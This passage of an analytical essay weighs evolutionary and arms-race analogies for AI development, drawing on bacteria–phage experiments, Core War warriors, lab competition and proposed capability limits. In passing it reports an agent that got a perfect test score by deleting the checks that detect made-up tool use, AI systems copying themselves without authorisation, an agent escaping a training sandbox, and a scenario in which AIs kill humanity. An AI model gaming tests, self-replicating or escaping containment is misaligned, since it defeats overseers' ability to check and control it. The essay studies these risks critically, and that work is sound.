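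Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, later condensed into a comment for *PNAS*, disputed how near the ecosystem scenario is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had described the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards it. Boudry answered that humans chose the coding tests that largely determine which of its agents reproduce. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had also argued that open models put selection in the hands of countless users, some of whom will want AIs that evade filters or attack other systems. Boudry compared these users to the many farmers who bred medieval crops, whose selection wasn't blind even though they had no central plan. He thought such varied preferences would make AIs less likely to all evolve towards selfishness.

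They disagreed most about whether the comparison with farm animals is reassuring. Farmers breed cows for milk, which has no effect on how easily people can control them, whereas developers select AIs for cognitive ability, which is what lets humans control other species. Boudry replied that chess computers have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But he and Friederich had described a chess program as having no conception of what it is or how it interacts with the world, and they expected developers to have strong incentives to build AIs that have one. Chess computers are therefore weak evidence about such AIs.

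*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeding AI can go wrong even while humans stay in charge. Breeders have to judge a complex AI by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model fails disastrously once in a million uses, there is a 99% chance that 10,000 tests will find nothing wrong, yet 100 million uses would produce about a hundred disasters.

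Tests can also reward the wrong thing. Lo and Zhao describe an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect made-up tool use. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge some progress in reading the internals of models, which could eventually let breeders judge models by more than their behaviour.

Müller and colleagues add that usefulness trades off against controllability. An agent that asks permission before every step is easy to control but not much use, so customers will tend to prefer one that asks less often. This is probably the best version of Hendrycks's argument, because it doesn't depend on blind selection. People could approve every copy of every model and still gradually lose control, if each reasonable purchase favored a slightly less controllable agent.

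When discussing how close the ecosystem scenario is, they cite reports that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions or authorisation, although they don't attribute this ability to evolution. Self-copying isn't enough for evolution, since the copies must also differ in ways that affect their success and that they pass on. Boudry thinks some AI will plausibly go feral one day, though he doubts it would be catastrophic.

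*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) suggests how regulators could check for this. Regulators would ask whether a system can create new instances by itself, whether its memories or code persist in them, what makes the instances vary, what rewards some over others, and what access they have to the outside world. Developers of powerful agents would also have to keep records of each system's ancestry. These checks would at least let the two sides argue about particular systems rather than how alarming the general trend is.

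### When the breeder is an AI

The argument so far assumes that the breeders are human. AI now writes much of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so AI systems may increasingly help decide what their successors are like. Boudry and Friederich argued that a self-improving AI would plan its own evolution, so selection would still not be blind. That is a good reason to doubt that AIs will become selfish in the way wild animals did. But whoever plans the selection does so for their own purposes. Dog breeders planned ahead for their own benefit rather than the dogs', and some breeds now have trouble breathing.

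Agents that plan can also aim at the wrong target. In another version of their model, Lo and Zhao have the agents improve towards a target that differs from the best behaviour. The agents approach it as fast as they would the right one, and trying more variants gets them to the wrong target sooner. The population recovers because a few individuals behaved correctly from the start and eventually outgrow the rest. This recovery can be extremely slow when the error is small. If the best strategy is to choose a given action 60% of the time and the agents aim for 55%, a lineage that starts with the best strategy as one in 10,000 of the population needs about 1,800 generations to become half of it.

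A companion paper, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), comes closer to the formal model that Cowen wanted. In its model, helping people uses resources that an AI could have used to copy itself. But AIs that share weights and infrastructure can all fail together, and people may then restore the ones that helped them. This alone can lead selection to favour some helpfulness, even if no AI intends to cooperate. It does so only if people are good enough at telling which AIs were helpful and AIs can't easily restore themselves.

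Both conditions can fail. AIs may evolve to recover without human help, and people may stop checking which AIs are helpful, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits. When checks are unreliable, harsh penalties can favour AIs that merely look helpful or that evade control. If people make AIs helpful by restricting which ones can spread, the helpfulness gradually disappears after the restrictions end, unless people keep favouring helpful AIs.

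## Do the ways biological arms races end predict how AI competition ends?

Dawkins and Krebs listed four possible outcomes of an arms race. One side may drive the other extinct. One side may reach its optimum, which stops the other from reaching its own. Both may reach a local optimum, where any small change would leave them worse off, as flowers and bees may have done. Or the race may cycle without reaching a stable end. The second and third outcomes are both stalemates, so there are three outcomes to look for in AI: stalemate, cycling and extinction.

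### How races end in biology

A race stalls when the drawbacks of the next improvement outweigh its benefits. Dawkins used forest trees as his example in *The Greatest Show on Earth* (2009). A tall trunk takes a lot of energy to grow, and its only use is to lift the leaves above those of neighbouring trees. Suppose each foot above the neighbours brings a tree light worth 10 units of energy, and a trunk h feet tall takes 0.05h² units to grow. In a forest 10 feet high, a tree that grows to 11 feet uses about 1 unit more and gains 10. Its descendants spread until the whole forest is 11 feet high, and then every tree uses the extra unit but gets no extra light. The forest stops getting taller at 100 feet, where another foot would take slightly more than 10 units. Each trunk then takes a hundred times as much energy as it did at 10 feet.

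The best-studied case of cycling is the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and its phage, a virus that infects bacteria. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* (Koskella and Brockhurst, 2014) reviews experiments that ran for about 450 bacterial generations. Both sides escalated for the first 200 to 250 generations, as the bacteria evolved to resist more types of phage and the phages evolved to infect more types of bacteria. But resistance alters molecules on the cell surface that the bacterium needs for other purposes, and phages that infect many types seem to grow more slowly. The escalation therefore stopped, and the two populations settled into cycles in which rare types kept becoming common.

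*Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011) suggests that many races end in fluctuating selection, as the *P. fluorescens* race did, because similar costs occur in many other species. Anything that lowers these costs should then prolong the escalation. In *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues found that escalation did last longer when they gave bacteria and viruses more nutrients.

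Extinction is harder to study. *Phage therapy for Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a review of phages as medicine, predicts that the fitness costs of an arms race will drive the phage or the bacterium extinct, though in *P. fluorescens* similar costs led to cycling. In *Bacteria–phage (co)evolution is constrained in a synthetic community across multiple bacteria–phage pairs*, researchers grew several bacteria with their phages, as separate pairs and in a mixed community. Only one pair coexisted for the full eight weeks in both settings. Coexistence evidently fails often, but a phage's disappearance from a flask doesn't prove that an arms race caused it.

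Extinction is more likely when the winner doesn't need the loser. A predator that eats only one species will usually starve before it catches the last of them. The brown tree snake could wipe out Guam's birds because it also ate lizards. A lineage may even cause its own extinction. *This Week's Citation Classic* (2008) quotes Dawkins and Krebs as writing that a runaway race "might eventually hasten extinction of the lineage".

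Some races stop because one side can't evolve a response to the other's latest change. In early experiments with the gut bacterium *E. coli*, the race lasted at most one and a half rounds before the bacteria evolved a resistance that the phages couldn't overcome. A bacterium can block a phage by losing or altering the molecule the phage attaches to, and many mutations do this. The phage needs a much more specific change to attach again. But such an ending may be temporary. In a later experiment, one phage evolved to attach to a different molecule, and a long race followed.

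### Programs that fight over a computer's memory

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, ran an arms race between AI-written programs in Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors share one simulated memory. A warrior wins by making its opponents crash, for example by overwriting their instructions. The researchers had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write and modify warriors, and kept the best performers of each behavioural type for further modification.

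They first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones:

| AI-written warriors | Share of human-written warriors beaten |
|---|---|
| One warrior, written in a single attempt | 1.7% |
| Eight attempts, counting a win by any of them | 22.1% |
| All the evolved warriors, counting a win by any of them | 89.1% (96.3% with draws) |
| One evolved warrior, on average | 27.9%, including draws |

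Evolution had produced specialists that could beat the opponent they had evolved against but not most others. In the main experiment, the researchers therefore ran many rounds, and each new warrior had to do well against the unchanged winners of earlier rounds. Over 96 runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior, the new warriors became better on average against human-written opponents they had never faced, and one beat 80% of them.

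Warriors from separate runs also became more alike in how they fared against the same opponents, although their code didn't. This convergence was weak and showed up only when the researchers pooled many runs. They estimated that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Within a run, behaviour also changed less from round to round, but this is partly a result of the method, because each new opponent makes up a smaller share of the total.

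The researchers counted a cycle whenever warrior A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. There were 77% fewer cycles when new warriors competed against as many as ten past winners instead of only the latest. An old trick doesn't work again if the defence against it is still in place. Many bacteria keep such defences using CRISPR, which stores fragments of phage DNA and uses them to recognise the phage later, though phages can evolve to escape it. Security teams keep records of old attacks for the same reason. If Core War is a guide, AI attack and defence should cycle less than bacteria and phages do, as long as keeping old defences takes few resources.

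Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, reports that strategies kept cycling in a simpler game. An attacker sends enemy units down a ten-lane board, and four defenders try to survive. Both sides were small neural networks that learned by trial and error over 500 games. According to Hill, the attacker learned to strike on both flanks, so the defenders learned to spread out. The attacker then placed a tough unit in front of a dangerous one, the defenders learned to concentrate their fire, and flanking became useful again.

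Hill's measurements don't establish this cycle. The graph of rising and falling survival times is an illustration, not data from a training run. After training, the attacker flanked in 94% of games and used the shielding tactic in 98%, so it must have used both in most games. These figures fit an attacker that kept adding tactics at least as well as one that rotated between them. Hill does have good evidence that the two sides drove each other's learning, since against defenders that moved at random, the attacker flanked in only 14% of games and used shielding in 21%.

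Neither game could end in the ways that matter most in real competition. A program can't go bankrupt if it loses, or buy a faster computer or bar its rivals from the next round if it wins. It also can't negotiate or leave, and there are no bystanders. The Core War experiment also kept every past winner unchanged, so it tested how one line of programs improves against its own past winners. In a real contest, those older opponents would be improving too.

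### Laboratories as trees

AI laboratories are in a symmetric race, as trees are. If the comparison holds, they will spend more and more to keep up with each other until another increase costs more than it earns. The race would then stall at a high level of spending, possibly far above what would be best for the laboratories as a group.

AI competition may lack two features of the forest, however. Each extra foot of trunk takes more resources than the last, and being tall does not make further growth easier. AI systems now do part of the research on their successors, so a laboratory that is ahead may spend less on its next advance. The trees in the example would never stop growing taller if each extra foot always took less than 10 units.

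The forest canopy also has room for many trees. A better comparison for AI competition might be the gap that opens when an old tree falls, which Dawkins describes as the start of a race among the saplings below. The sapling that fills the gap takes the light, and those left in its shade may never get another chance. So forests contain both a stalemate and a winner-take-all race, and we can't tell from the analogy alone which one AI laboratories are in.

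The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* (2025) has two endings, both closer to the gap than the canopy. In one, the United States and China keep racing, and their most advanced AIs reach an agreement instead of one destroying the other. The AIs then kill humanity, including the people who built them. In the other, the leading American company slows down and keeps control of its AI, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* quotes a description of these outcomes as "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power".

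Séb Krier of Google objected that *Plan A*, the project's more optimistic successor, assumes advanced AI will come as "a unitary entity with drives of its own", and Boudry agrees. The project replied that its scenario contains many AIs with different goals. Boudry thinks this misses the point, because Krier doubted that any single AI would have coherent drives. If Krier is right, the extinction ending becomes much less likely. The other ending remains possible, because people can use an AI to seize power even if it has no drives of its own.

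*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, predicts a stalemate between states. If one state seemed close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by cyberattack and if necessary by bombing data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Rivals would deliberately make further progress harder, whereas trees stop growing taller because wood takes a lot of resources to produce.

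The main objection is that a state can only deter what it can see. Missile tests are hard to hide, but a better training method may leave no trace outside the lab. If states misjudge a rival's progress, they may attack too early or too late. The threat of sabotage also gives them a reason to hide and fortify their data centres, which could start another race.

### Could laboratories agree on a limit?

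If every tree stopped at 10 feet, as in Dawkins's imaginary Forest of Friendship, all would get the same light with far less wood. Blind selection can't maintain that limit, because the first tree to reach 11 feet comes out ahead, but people can. The blog post *Wheat and rice fields are “forests of friendship”* says modern cereals are short because breeders and farmers choose which plants to grow. Short varieties wouldn't last long in competition with tall ones.

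In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a limit of this kind for AI in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a laboratory would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

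That is a little harsh, because OpenAI said it had paused work on its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training sandbox. But a limit won't hold without the missing details. In the forest, for example, a fine of 20 units would deter a tree that stands to gain 9 units only if the chance of catching it were above 45%.

A limit also needs a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), responding for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, said perplexity is useful but leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to the Chinese report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), he pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4.5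 predicts text better than its o3 but scores lower on Anthropic's overall measure of capability, 137 against 149. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3.

Kaplan had two other criticisms. A laboratory could meet the limit with almost no sacrifice by changing its training so that the figure looks worse while the model stays as capable. And if only the first stage had a limit, laboratories would put more effort into the second, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Trees under a height limit would likewise keep competing, perhaps by growing wider crowns. Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

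Still, OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged figures, which trees can't do. Pachocki published OpenAI's even though he said this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan then published Anthropic's. Rivals that can measure each other's progress have at least the start of a way to enforce a limit.

Competition law may hinder an agreement between AI companies to slow down. Dawkins compared his trees' pact to a "trades union restrictive practice", and competition law exists partly to stop companies from making such pacts. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government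 for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. A government-imposed limit would largely avoid this problem, and the government would act as the farmer, a role missing from OpenAI's proposal.

### Do arms races have permanent winners?

Boudry's reading of the biology is more reassuring. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, but adds that "arms races rarely end in the permanent victory of one party over another", that parasites almost never kill off their host populations, and that viruses often evolve to become less lethal.

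The races we can observe in nature are a biased sample, because the ones that ended quickly have mostly disappeared. Suppose ten races begin every century. Nine end in extinction after a hundred years, and the tenth lasts a million. A biologist looking at any one time would find about 10,000 long races and nine short ones, and might conclude that extinction is rare, even though 90% of races end that way within a century.

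Laboratory experiments avoid this bias because researchers see every race from the start. Their results only partly support Boudry. Koskella and Brockhurst conclude that sustained coevolution is common but not universal. The early *E. coli* races stopped almost at once, and most pairs in the eight-week experiment failed to last in every setting. Races may end early more often in flasks than in nature, because flasks have few hiding places and no newcomers.

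His point about viruses depends on how they spread. A virus that needs its host to walk around and meet others may do better if it is mild, but many phages can't spread without bursting the cell they infect. Similarly, an AI that copied itself between computers might do best by leaving them running, but one that gained nothing from its victims' survival would be under no pressure to spare them.

Biological winners also have little power to make a victory permanent. A tree that fills a gap in the forest canopy eventually dies and the gap reopens, and no species can prevent new competitors from evolving. But a company or state with a large enough lead in AI could buy up the supply of chips, sabotage rival projects or change the law to keep others out. Permanent victory may be rare in nature partly because no animal or plant can plan for it.

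Even if Boudry is right that neither side usually wins, a stalemate can still harm everyone else. The trees in a mature forest are in a stalemate, and hardly any light reaches the plants beneath them. Attackers and defenders could likewise stay evenly matched for decades while hospitals keep losing patient records, and AI laboratories could stay level while all of them release systems that nobody can control.
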